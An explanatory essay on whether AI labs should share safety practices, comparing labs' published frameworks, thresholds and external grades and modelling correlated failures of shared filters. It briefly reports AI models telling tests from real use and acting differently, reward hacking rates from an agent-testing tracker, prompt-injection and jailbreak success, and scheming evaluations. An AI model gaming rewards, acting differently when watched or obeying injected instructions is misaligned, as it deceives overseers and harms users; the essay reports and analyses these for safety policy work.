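# Should AI Labs Share the Same Safety Practices or Keep Different Ones?

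## What it means for AI labs to share or vary safety practices

In AI policy, "labs" are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Before releasing a model, a lab tests it for dangerous abilities, restricts what users can get out of it, and usually publishes some account of both. A safety practice is any test, rule, training method, restriction or disclosure that a lab uses to try to find or reduce the risks of its models.

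Labs developed most of these practices on their own, and the results are similar in some places and quite different in others. Whether they should differ is disputed. In mid-September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that competition and legal liability give each lab enough reason to act on safety by itself, as Thomas (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that these three Meta rivals planned a standards body of their own.

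### From a trained model to a released one

Suppose a lab has just trained a model and wants to sell access to it. (The steps below overlap in practice, since labs also test during training and after release.)

The lab first runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. For biological weapons, the test might be a set of hard laboratory questions or an uplift trial, which compares novices who have the model's help on a task with novices who don't. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of its earlier models, it ran uplift trials, checked how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen the model could automate, and scored it on the public benchmark LAB-Bench. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes these tests in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Labs also use red teams, people who play the attacker and adapt their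 attempts to the particular model.

A reassuring score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do. In an October 2024 entry on its safety policy web page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Models can also increasingly tell a test from real use and behave differently in the two, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts.

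The lab then decides whether the results call for stronger protections. Many labs have set the rule for this in advance in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that trigger stronger protections. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, a model crosses the first biological threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Tests don't always show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several labs announced that they could not rule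 out that a new model had done so, and they applied the stronger protections as a precaution.

If the lab in this example does the same, it needs safeguards, which are measures that keep a dangerous capability from causing harm. The plan Anthropic published in 2024 had four layers. Access controls set how strict the other protections are for each group of users, with some flexibility for vetted partners. Classifiers, which are AI models trained to spot dangerous content, screen requests and answers in real time. Slower monitors examine the material in more depth, and a response procedure patches any new "jailbreak", a way of wording a request to get around the restrictions. The lab must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any of those filters.

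After assessing its own work, the lab may bring in a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models and weighs it against the benefits in its Risk Reports, which it aims to submit to independent reviewers. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body attached to the company, has had the power to approve its choice of reviewers. As of February 2026, however, Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audit of whether labs follow their frameworks.

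Finally, the lab releases the model with a system card, which describes how the lab trained and tested the model and what its limits are. If something goes wrong afterwards, the lab may file an incident report, and California and the European Union have begun to include such reporting in their rules.

### The layers at which labs can be alike

The lab in this example made a choice at every step, and another lab could copy some of those choices and not others. "Should labs do the same thing?" is therefore several questions, most of which fall into seven layers.

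| Layer | What labs would have in common | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and units | Definitions of terms such as "risk", and a unit in which to count harm | How much harm a lab will accept |
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Which facts a lab publishes, in what form and after which events | What the lab does about them |
| Thresholds | The level of capability that triggers stronger protection | How the lab measures that level |
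| Test methods | The tests and the way of running them | How the lab reads a borderline score |
| Outside evaluators | The organisations that check the work | How much access each lab gives them |
| Safeguards and alignment training | Filters, monitors, and ways of training a model to behave as its developers intend | The models underneath |
| Governance templates | Kinds of board, committee and written framework | What those boards and committees decide |

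Vocabulary seems to be the least harmful thing for labs to share, and international standards for it already exist, but word choice can still matter. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes its risk terms from one of these standards, ISO 31073, but prefers "risk mitigation" to the broader standard term "risk treatment", because a company can "treat" a risk by accepting it or passing it to someone else, and neither reduces the harm.

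Labs can agree on which risks to test for but set different thresholds for them. For example, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all name biological weapons as a risk to test for, but their thresholds, which METR quotes side by side, differ. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it gives a novice enough help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model meets Google DeepMind's threshold if its help to actors with low to medium resources would add to expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Microsoft rates a model "high" if it gives meaningful help to a medium-skilled person with a known weapon, or to an expert with a new one. The same test results could easily put a model over one lab's threshold but not another's.

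The gap is wider for cyberattacks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that OpenAI has two threshold levels for them and Google DeepMind has one. Anthropic has had none since it rewrote its policy in February 2026, though it still runs the tests. OpenAI's lower level and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same harm, but OpenAI defines its level by what the model can do, and Google DeepMind by the extra harm that would follow. A model that automates break-ins which criminals already carry out cheaply could therefore cross OpenAI's lower threshold but not Google DeepMind's, because it has the capability but may add very little to the damage.

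Anterola and colleagues propose to translate both kinds of threshold into one unit, expected harm per year. For each type of attack they calculate

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by each success. The sum of the differences between the figures with AI and without it is the harm that AI adds. Two labs could adopt this unit and still set their thresholds at different heights. They would have converged on the first layer in the table and stayed apart on the third, and an outsider could at least see by how much.

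Labs may also come to share a practice through imitation or law rather than agreement, and people who dispute the method sometimes want the same result. Zuckerberg, in the remarks that Thomas reported, said that Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas, called this "industry best practice" and added that "other labs can just do this too". Unlike Zuckerberg, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a coordinated slowdown. But he has also committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, in an announcement reported in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Both men support outside evaluation, though they differ over how labs should come to adopt it and perhaps over how much access to give.

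### Variety between labs, variety within a lab, and unequal effort

When people praise or deplore the "diversity" of safety practices they may have any of three things in mind.

One kind of variety is between labs, when their practices differ enough to fail in different conditions. If one lab looks for deception by reading a model's written reasoning and another by examining its internal computations, the second method may catch a deceptive model that the first misses.

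Another is variety among the protections inside a single lab. Engineers call this defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues compare it to controlling infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together give protection that none of them could give alone. Anthropic is attempting the same with its four layers.

Labs can each have several layers of safeguards without any variety between labs, or the reverse. If five labs all install the same four layers, each is well protected against the failure of any one layer, but a trick that beats all four at one lab will probably beat them at the others. If each lab instead relies on a single safeguard that no other lab uses, the industry is diverse, but each lab has no backup when its safeguard fails.

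An attacker has to get through every layer of safeguards inside a lab, but an attacker who fails against one lab's model can try another's. Variety between labs therefore doesn't add protection the way extra layers within a lab do. It may make it less likely that one flaw exposes every lab at once, and it gives labs different experience to learn from.

The safeguards within a single lab can also be less varied than the number of layers suggests. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how one unusual input can defeat several AI agents at once if they are meant to back one another up but run on the same or a similar language model. The same worry would apply to a lab whose filter and monitor both came from one family of models.

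Some labs differ from others only by doing less. If lab A runs ten tests and lab B runs three of the same ten, A's tests would catch any danger that B's could, so B's omissions add no knowledge or protection. If B instead ran three tests that A had never thought of, it might catch something A would miss, even though it would still be doing less work. When labs differ, it therefore matters whether the unusual lab could catch something the rest would miss. Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold, as Anterola and colleagues describe it, seems unlikely to help in this way. The company still runs tests, but under its policy no result commits it to adding safeguards, and having no threshold is hardly a different view of where the threshold should be.

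### The case for common practices and the case for varied ones

One argument for common practices is that every lab's models affect the same world, so a careful lab cannot make up for a careless one. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, because if one developer pauses to put protections in place while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anterola and colleagues argue that differences between frameworks make this worse, because a lab with a looser or vaguer threshold can claim to meet much the same commitments as its competitors, which puts pressure on them to loosen theirs. A common minimum would relieve that pressure and leave any lab free to be stricter. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and developers need to adopt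 them and share information even with competitors. If one lab has a fix that works, no one seems to benefit when the others go without it.

One reason for labs to keep different safety practices is that people know little about which ones work. Bengio and colleagues judge the effectiveness of safety frameworks uncertain, and they warn that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work. If every lab adopts the same method, they all share its flaws, and their agreement will look like evidence that the method is sound. *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026) compares this to a crop monoculture, which does best in the conditions for which farmers bred it and can fail utterly in others. True independence is hard to achieve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews experiments in which programs written by different AI models failed the same tests far more often than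 independence would predict. But variety still helped in those experiments, which is a reason to preserve it. A lab that chooses its own practices can also act immediately, without waiting for others. Zuckerberg said Meta held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would" (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI slowdown*, 2026).

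## How alike the labs' safety practices are in 2026

Safety frameworks are the easiest of the labs' practices to compare, because they are public and cover similar topics. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. That edition was still the latest in November 2026.

### What the twelve frameworks contain

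METR looked for nine elements in each framework and found three of them in all twelve.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | |
| Accountability | 12 | |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
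| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Capability elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do, is the rarest element, even though a threshold does little good if the tests miss the capability.

Six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, G42 (a technology group in Abu Dhabi), Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon's lacks one. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA account for thirteen of the nineteen gaps.

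Some of the elements are easy to include. METR counts accountability as included if a company states an intention to set up internal and external oversight, and all twelve companies do. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which graded the same companies' frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI, gave seven of the twelve a zero for the involvement of internal auditors.

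The frameworks also largely cover the same main dangers. Biological or chemical weapons appear in every framework except Cohere's, and cyberattacks appear in some form in every one except Naver's. Coverage of other risks varies more. Six frameworks cover automated AI research, in which models speed up the development of better models. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA include manipulation or persuasion, and only Cohere and NVIDIA include unlawful discrimination.

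A lab may leave out a danger on purpose, or because it hasn't got round to it yet. Cohere leaves out self-replicating AI and nuclear weapons because it considers the studies of these risks methodologically immature, which is a real disagreement with the other labs. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies don't explain their omissions, so an outsider can't tell whether they are deliberate.

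These counts also cover only the twelve companies that chose to publish a framework, and the industry as a whole is less uniform. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six others that promised a framework at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 but had not produced one, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek never made the promise. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still calling on all four to publish full frameworks in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

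Some of the twelve frameworks have changed since METR compared them. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy for 2026, and Google DeepMind issued a new version of its framework in April 2026. OpenAI last updated its framework in April 2025. In a separate May 2026 document on how it complies with new laws, OpenAI (2026) described that framework as still the foundation of its approach.

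METR's count for halting development is probably the most outdated. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. The four labs may now be more alike on this point because each promises less than before.

### One model under three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all nine elements in METR's comparison, so the differences between them are in the clauses themselves. The table shows each lab's biological thresholds and its number of levels for cyberattacks.

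| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets biological help from the model | People with basic technical training | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the help must make possible | A weapon that could do catastrophic damage | A known biological or chemical threat | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
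| Cyber levels | None | Two | One |

(The Google DeepMind wording on biology is from its September 2025 version, as METR quotes it. The other entries reflect the versions of July 2026 for Anthropic, April 2025 for OpenAI and April 2026 for Google DeepMind.)

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have two levels for biology, but the levels don't match. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the threshold in the table is the lower level, "High". A model reaches the upper level, "Critical", if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, with the right equipment, it can engineer or synthesise a threat with no human involved. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a "tracked" level, for risks that are significant but not yet severe, below its existing "critical" level. So "critical" is the top level at both companies, but Google DeepMind's version seems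 much closer to OpenAI's "High" than to OpenAI's "Critical".

In an extreme case, the same model would probably trigger the same response at each lab. A model that could reliably guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, for example, would cross all three biological thresholds.

Suppose instead that the model helps a biology graduate make a known toxin that could kill a few dozen people. Read literally, OpenAI's definition would make the model "High", because the toxin is a known threat and the graduate counts as a novice. OpenAI might read the clause more narrowly, since it says its thresholds concern severe harm. The model would stay below Anthropic's threshold unless the toxin could do catastrophic damage. Google DeepMind's classification would depend on an estimate of how many more people would attempt such an attack and succeed, and it might well place the model at its tracked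 level.

The labs could also agree that a model clearly crosses their thresholds and still release it with different protections. Suppose several freely available models can already give the same help. Neither OpenAI's baseline (the tools of 2021) nor Google DeepMind's (a world without generative AI) counts those models, so they don't lower the new model's rating at either lab. But when Google DeepMind decides whether its safeguards are good enough, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. The company reasons that if those models are equally capable and have few protections, its own release probably adds little risk.

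OpenAI and Google DeepMind also require safeguards at different stages. OpenAI requires a model that reaches "High" to have safeguards against misuse before release and appropriate security during development. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards against misuse during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Google DeepMind's rules on misuse require such safeguards only for external deployment. Google DeepMind requires protection for the model's weights earlier, but it can accept less security than it recommends if it judges that level adequate.

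This difference mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI was testing a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model at that level while it is still in development. If Google DeepMind had gotten the same results, the model would presumably have crossed DeepMind's single cyber threshold, but DeepMind's rules would not have required safeguards against misuse until external release. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so it would not have called for any particular response.

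Anthropic could still have acted, and some evidence suggests it would have. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, and cites it as an example of capabilities that companies thought too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Anthropic was more cautious with Mythos than its thresholds required. Two labs with quite different written rules can therefore make decisions about a frightening model that look much the same.

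Even where the labs' thresholds match, their frameworks don't specify in advance which protections are required. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google DeepMind requires the remaining risk to be at an "acceptable level", and it may wait until a model reaches the threshold to choose specific measures. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tracked level but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability. A similar criticism could be made of OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" standard.

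### What the grades measure

METR's counts show whether a clause exists, while Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much it commits the company to. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". They then weighted the criteria by importance and combined them into four areas that counted equally.

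Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. These scores are low, but the benchmark is deliberately demanding and comes from industries with decades of practice.

For the question of how alike the labs are, the most useful number is the score of a composite framework that doesn't exist. For each criterion, Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any company had achieved, and then combined those scores with the usual weights:

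C = Σ wᵢ × max(sᵢ₁, …, sᵢ₁₂)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ₁ to sᵢ₁₂ are the twelve companies' scores on it. The composite scored 54%.

Anthropic's score of 34% is 20 points below C, the composite score from combining the best clause on each criterion. Many of the best clauses must therefore belong to its competitors, so the labs can't be ranked in an order where each does everything the labs below it do and a bit more.

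The same comparison can be made within each area.

| Area | Best single company | Composite | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% | 26 points |
| Risk identification | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% | 15 points |
| Risk treatment | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% | 13 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% | 11 points |

Good clauses are most scattered across companies in governance, where even the best company could copy a lot from the others. In risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, the best company could gain little this way because no company has much worth copying. The companies are alike here mostly in what they leave vague, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

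A company can fall short of the composite just by leaving out something another company included, so the gaps don't prove that the labs have different and equally good ideas. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and might be different now.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses more than the companies' frameworks. For its July 2026 index, it gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven experts graded the companies in six domains, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

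The grades can be converted to numbers and compared with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. Among the eight companies in both editions, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 1.69 to 2.19 points, on a scale that runs to 4.3. The top three companies' scores barely changed, Meta's rose, and the other four fell. At face value, the leading labs have stayed close together while most of the rest have dropped further behind. Some of the change may be due to the institute adding two indicators and one reviewer.

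The two assessments both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but they aren't fully independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence when grading safety frameworks, though its own reviewers did the scoring. The order can change when assessments measure different things. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, a project that also looks at matters such as safety research, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

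### What a document cannot show about conduct

A lab may do more or less than its framework says, so a score based on the framework can be too low or too high. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI as a lab that did less. It released its Grok 4 model without a model card (much the same as a system card), although it had committed in its framework to sharing its test results. An earlier draft of that framework set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. xAI published the final version after the release, without those thresholds.

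A lab can also score well with weak practices. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a lab had set thresholds, so a lab could get credit for a threshold so high that no test would catch a dangerous model in time. It could also get credit for promising an outside audit, then hire an auditor without the necessary expertise.

The Future of Life Institute has some of the same difficulties. It has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and it often can't tell a lab with poor safety from a lab that discloses little. Four of the nine companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) didn't answer its survey, and all four are in the bottom half of the table. They may well deserve to be there, but without their answers it's hard to tell how far behind the other labs they are.

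### Which layers are close to uniform

The labs are most alike in the kinds of safety documents they publish and the headings in those documents. A large Western lab now typically has a safety framework that covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, commits the lab to safeguards, and allows for later revision.

Disclosure is similar among the leading labs and much weaker at the others. For information sharing, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a B-, and every other company it graded a D+ or lower.

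The labs' thresholds take the same form but differ in substance, as the toxin and Astra cases show. Their testing is harder to compare. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment, but they could have earned the same grade with different tests. The institute praised OpenAI for its external testing and the breadth of its evaluations, and Anthropic for its work on whether models can do AI research autonomously or scheme against their developers. Their commitments to outside review also differ. Anthropic's framework includes commitments to third-party audits, whereas the institute was still asking Google DeepMind and Meta to set up audits of their frameworks.

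The effects of safeguards and training differ more between labs than their written policies do. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that tests how models behave as autonomous agents. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and two of Anthropic's models in 4.1%, but xAI's Grok 4.7 did so in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google DeepMind had the best results on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers compromised its Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the worst model, which was one of NVIDIA's.

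Some of this variation must come from differences between the models, because Flash and Argon come from the same lab under the same safety framework. Still, a customer choosing a model would learn little about either kind of failure from its developer's framework.

All twelve frameworks address accountability, but the companies' governance arrangements differ. Stelling and colleagues found only one company, Anthropic, that documents in detail a role like that of an executive risk officer. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews risks, but the company's leaders can overrule it, a power the Future of Life Institute wants removed. The institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

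## How sharing a practice changes the odds of one failure and of many

Labs with similar safety frameworks still test and protect their models in different ways, and it isn't obvious whether they would be safer if they all did the same thing. Part of the answer can be calculated. Suppose five labs each have their own filter to block requests for help with weapons. Each filter has a 5% chance of failing, meaning that it has a serious flaw and someone finds it.

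### One failure or five

If the filters fail independently, a failure at one lab is no evidence about the others. The chance that all five hold is then 0.95⁵, or about 77.4%, and the chance that at least one fails is the remainder:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6%

If five labs each have an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. But if the labs all install the same filter, and any flaw in it affects every lab, then either all of them fail or none do.

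| | Five separate filters | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| No lab fails | 77.4% | 95% |
| Exactly one fails | 20.4% | 0% |
| Two, three or four fail | 2.3% | 0% |
| All five fail | 0.00003% | 5% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The expected number of failures is the same in both columns, because it is five labs times 5%. Sharing an equally reliable filter only makes labs fail at the same time, so failures happen less often but involve many more labs at once.

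Whether sharing is better depends on how the harm grows with the number of labs that fail. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, sharing cuts the risk from 22.6% to 5%. This could be true of a terrorist who needs help from only one capable model and can try all five. If every failure adds the same amount of harm, sharing doesn't change the average harm.

If harm grows faster than the number of failures, sharing a filter increases the expected harm. For example, if harm grows with the square of the number of failures, two failures do four times the harm of one, and five do 25 times as much. The expected harm is then 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 units with the shared filter and 0.30 units with separate filters (the variance of the number of failures, 0.2375, plus the square of its mean, 0.0625).

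Harm might well grow like this, because customers of the failed labs can move to a lab that hasn't failed, and defenders can use its models to find and repair the damage. If recovery requires at least three unaffected labs out of five, the chance of having too few is about 0.12% with separate filters and 5% with a shared one.

### How good the shared practice has to be

Labs that agree on one practice might pick the best one available, or they might settle for the weakest one that everybody will accept. Let q be the chance that the shared practice fails. Sharing does as well as keeping different practices when q equals the figure in the table below, and better when q is lower.

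| What the harm depends on | Break-even value of q |
|---|---|
| One failure is enough | 22.6% |
| Harm is proportional to the number of failures | 5% |
| Harm grows with the square of the number | 1.2% |
| Three failures are enough, but two are not | 0.12% |
| All five labs must fail | 0.00003% |

If one lab's failure is enough to cause the harm, a shared practice could be four and a half times as likely to fail as each of the practices it replaced without leaving the labs worse off. But if the harm occurs only when every lab fails, no realistic practice is reliable enough to justify sharing it.

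The result for a single failure looks even stranger if the labs start out unequal. Suppose four labs each have a 2% chance of failure and the fifth has a 17% chance, again averaging 5%. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one lab fails is 23.4%. If all five adopted the worst lab's practice, and it failed everywhere or nowhere, that chance would fall to 17%, so copying the worst lab would seem to make everyone safer.

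The improvement depends entirely on the failures coinciding, which sharing a practice doesn't guarantee. Five labs could put the same filter on different models and have different staff maintain it, so the filter could fail at one lab and not at another. If all five adopted the practice with a 17% chance of failure and their failures stayed independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 61%.

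Copying the best lab is much safer. If all five labs adopt the 2% practice, the chance of at least one failure is 2% if they fail together and 9.6% if they fail independently, both far below 23.4%. So where a single failure is enough to cause disaster, the dependable reason to share a practice is that it is better than what most labs have now, and any benefit from labs failing together is extra.

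### Layers inside one lab

An attacker has to beat every layer inside a lab, so it is always bad for those layers to fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, and any one is enough to keep the system safe, the chance that they all fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they all fail in the same conditions, the chance is 10%, ten times that of the single technique.

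Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable technique is often more useful than a reliable one if it fails in different conditions from the techniques already in use. Suppose a lab has a filter that fails 10% of the time and is choosing a second layer. If the second layer fails only 5% of the time, but always in cases where the filter has failed too, the system fails 5% of the time. With a second layer that fails 10% of the time, independently of the filter, the system would fail 1% of the time.

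One calculation can cover both kinds of variety. In this example, each of the five labs has two layers that each fail 10% of the time.

- If the two layers are independent, each lab has a 1% chance of failure, and the chance that at least one of five independent labs fails is 4.9%.
- If the two layers at each lab fail together, each lab has a 10% chance, and the chance that at least one lab fails rises to 41%.
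- If the two layers are independent, but all the labs use the same pair and fail together, the chance is 1%.

A single breach is therefore least likely when the layers within each lab differ from one another and all the labs use the same set. But the 1% is then also the chance that all five labs are breached at once. If the labs failed independently, that chance would be 1 in 10 billion.

### When failures are partly shared

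Real labs are somewhere between complete independence and complete sharing. Engineers who design backup systems often describe this partial dependence with a single number, the beta factor (β). It is the probability that, when one component fails, a common cause has also made the others fail. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reviews how engineers use it.

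To apply it to the five labs, split each lab's 5% chance of failure into two parts. A share β of it comes from causes that hit every lab at once, and the rest comes from causes peculiar to that lab. With p for the 5%, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − βp) × (1 − (1 − β)p)⁵

and the chance that all five fail is very nearly βp, unless β is close to zero.

| β | At least one lab fails | All five fail |
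|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 0.07 | 21.5% | 0.35% |
| 0.2 | 19.3% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 15.8% | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

Littlewood cites an earlier hardware study that claimed to have some data for values of β between 0.07 and 0.4. Nobody has a comparable range for AI labs' safety practices, so the table only illustrates how the risks would change.

Raising β from 0 (no overlap) to 0.07 makes total failure about 11,000 times more likely, but lowers the chance of at least one failure only from 22.6% to 21.5%. Above 0.07, both probabilities change roughly linearly with β. At a β of 0.4, the labs get about 40% of the reduction in the chance of at least one failure that complete sharing would bring, and run about 40% of its risk of total failure.

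Common causes also raise the standard that each component has to meet. Littlewood repeats an example of a system that works as long as two of its three components do and must fail less than once in 1,000 times. If the components were independent, each could fail 1.8% of the time. With a realistic allowance for common causes, each could fail only about 0.5% of the time.

Engineers usually treat the beta factor, β, as fixed, so that halving a component's failures also halves the failures it shares with the others. But Littlewood points out that common faults may differ in kind from the rest. If ordinary testing mostly removes faults peculiar to one component, β rises as the components improve. Five labs could then each become more reliable and still be about as likely as before to fail together.

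### Why working separately is not enough

Even if the labs don't talk to each other, β usually won't be near zero. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied programs that separate teams write to do the same job, and they explain in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that some inputs are hard for everyone.

Littlewood illustrates the idea with an emergency cooling system that has two pumps but needs only one. If the first pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the second is more likely than usual to fail too. His software example is an aircraft landing in severe wind shear, where every team finds it harder to program the right response than for level flight in good weather.

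Let θ(x) be the chance that a program fails on input x, if it is chosen at random from all the programs that teams might have written. The average of θ(x) over all inputs is p, the ordinary failure rate. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so the chance that both fail is

E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

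If two teams' failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be p², with no variance term. Since a variance is never negative, the chance that teams working separately both fail is at least p², and it is higher whenever some inputs are harder than others.

For the labs, x can be the kind of attack. Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds. Every lab's filter stops nine of them and has a 50% chance of failing against the tenth. Each filter then fails in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of cases, as before. Two separately built filters both fail in 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5% of cases, ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent. The extra 2.25 percentage points are the variance in the chance of failure across kinds of attack.

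With five such filters, the chance that at least one fails is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 9.7%, and the chance that all five fail is 0.1 × 0.5⁵, or 0.31%. The labs' failures are therefore already correlated, even though the labs have never shared anything. Moving to one common filter would about halve the chance of any failure, from 9.7% to 5%, and make total failure 16 times as likely. If the filters failed independently, the same move would make total failure 160,000 times as likely. The case for sharing and the case against it are therefore both weaker than they appear from the first table.

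Labs can escape this limit if they use methods that find different things difficult. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in this way in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Method A now has its own difficulty function θ_A, with average p_A, and method B has θ_B and p_B. The chance that both fail is

E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative. If method A fails half the time on one of the ten kinds of attack, and method B fails half the time on a different one, each still fails 5% of the time overall, but they never fail on the same attack, which is better than if their failures were independent.

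Labs probably won't end up with methods that have different weaknesses just by choosing independently, because people who choose freely often choose the same obvious method. Someone has to look for a method with different weaknesses. Reading a model's written reasoning and examining its internal computations might fail in different cases, provided that a deceptive model's internal computations still show signs of deception when its written reasoning looks innocent.

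These formulas are hard to apply in practice. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats the Eckhardt and Lee model as essentially conceptual because the variance in difficulty is so hard to estimate. People can sometimes measure how often systems fail together instead. For pairs of AI systems in which one writes software and the other checks it, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means independence, and the pair of filters above would have a ratio of 10.

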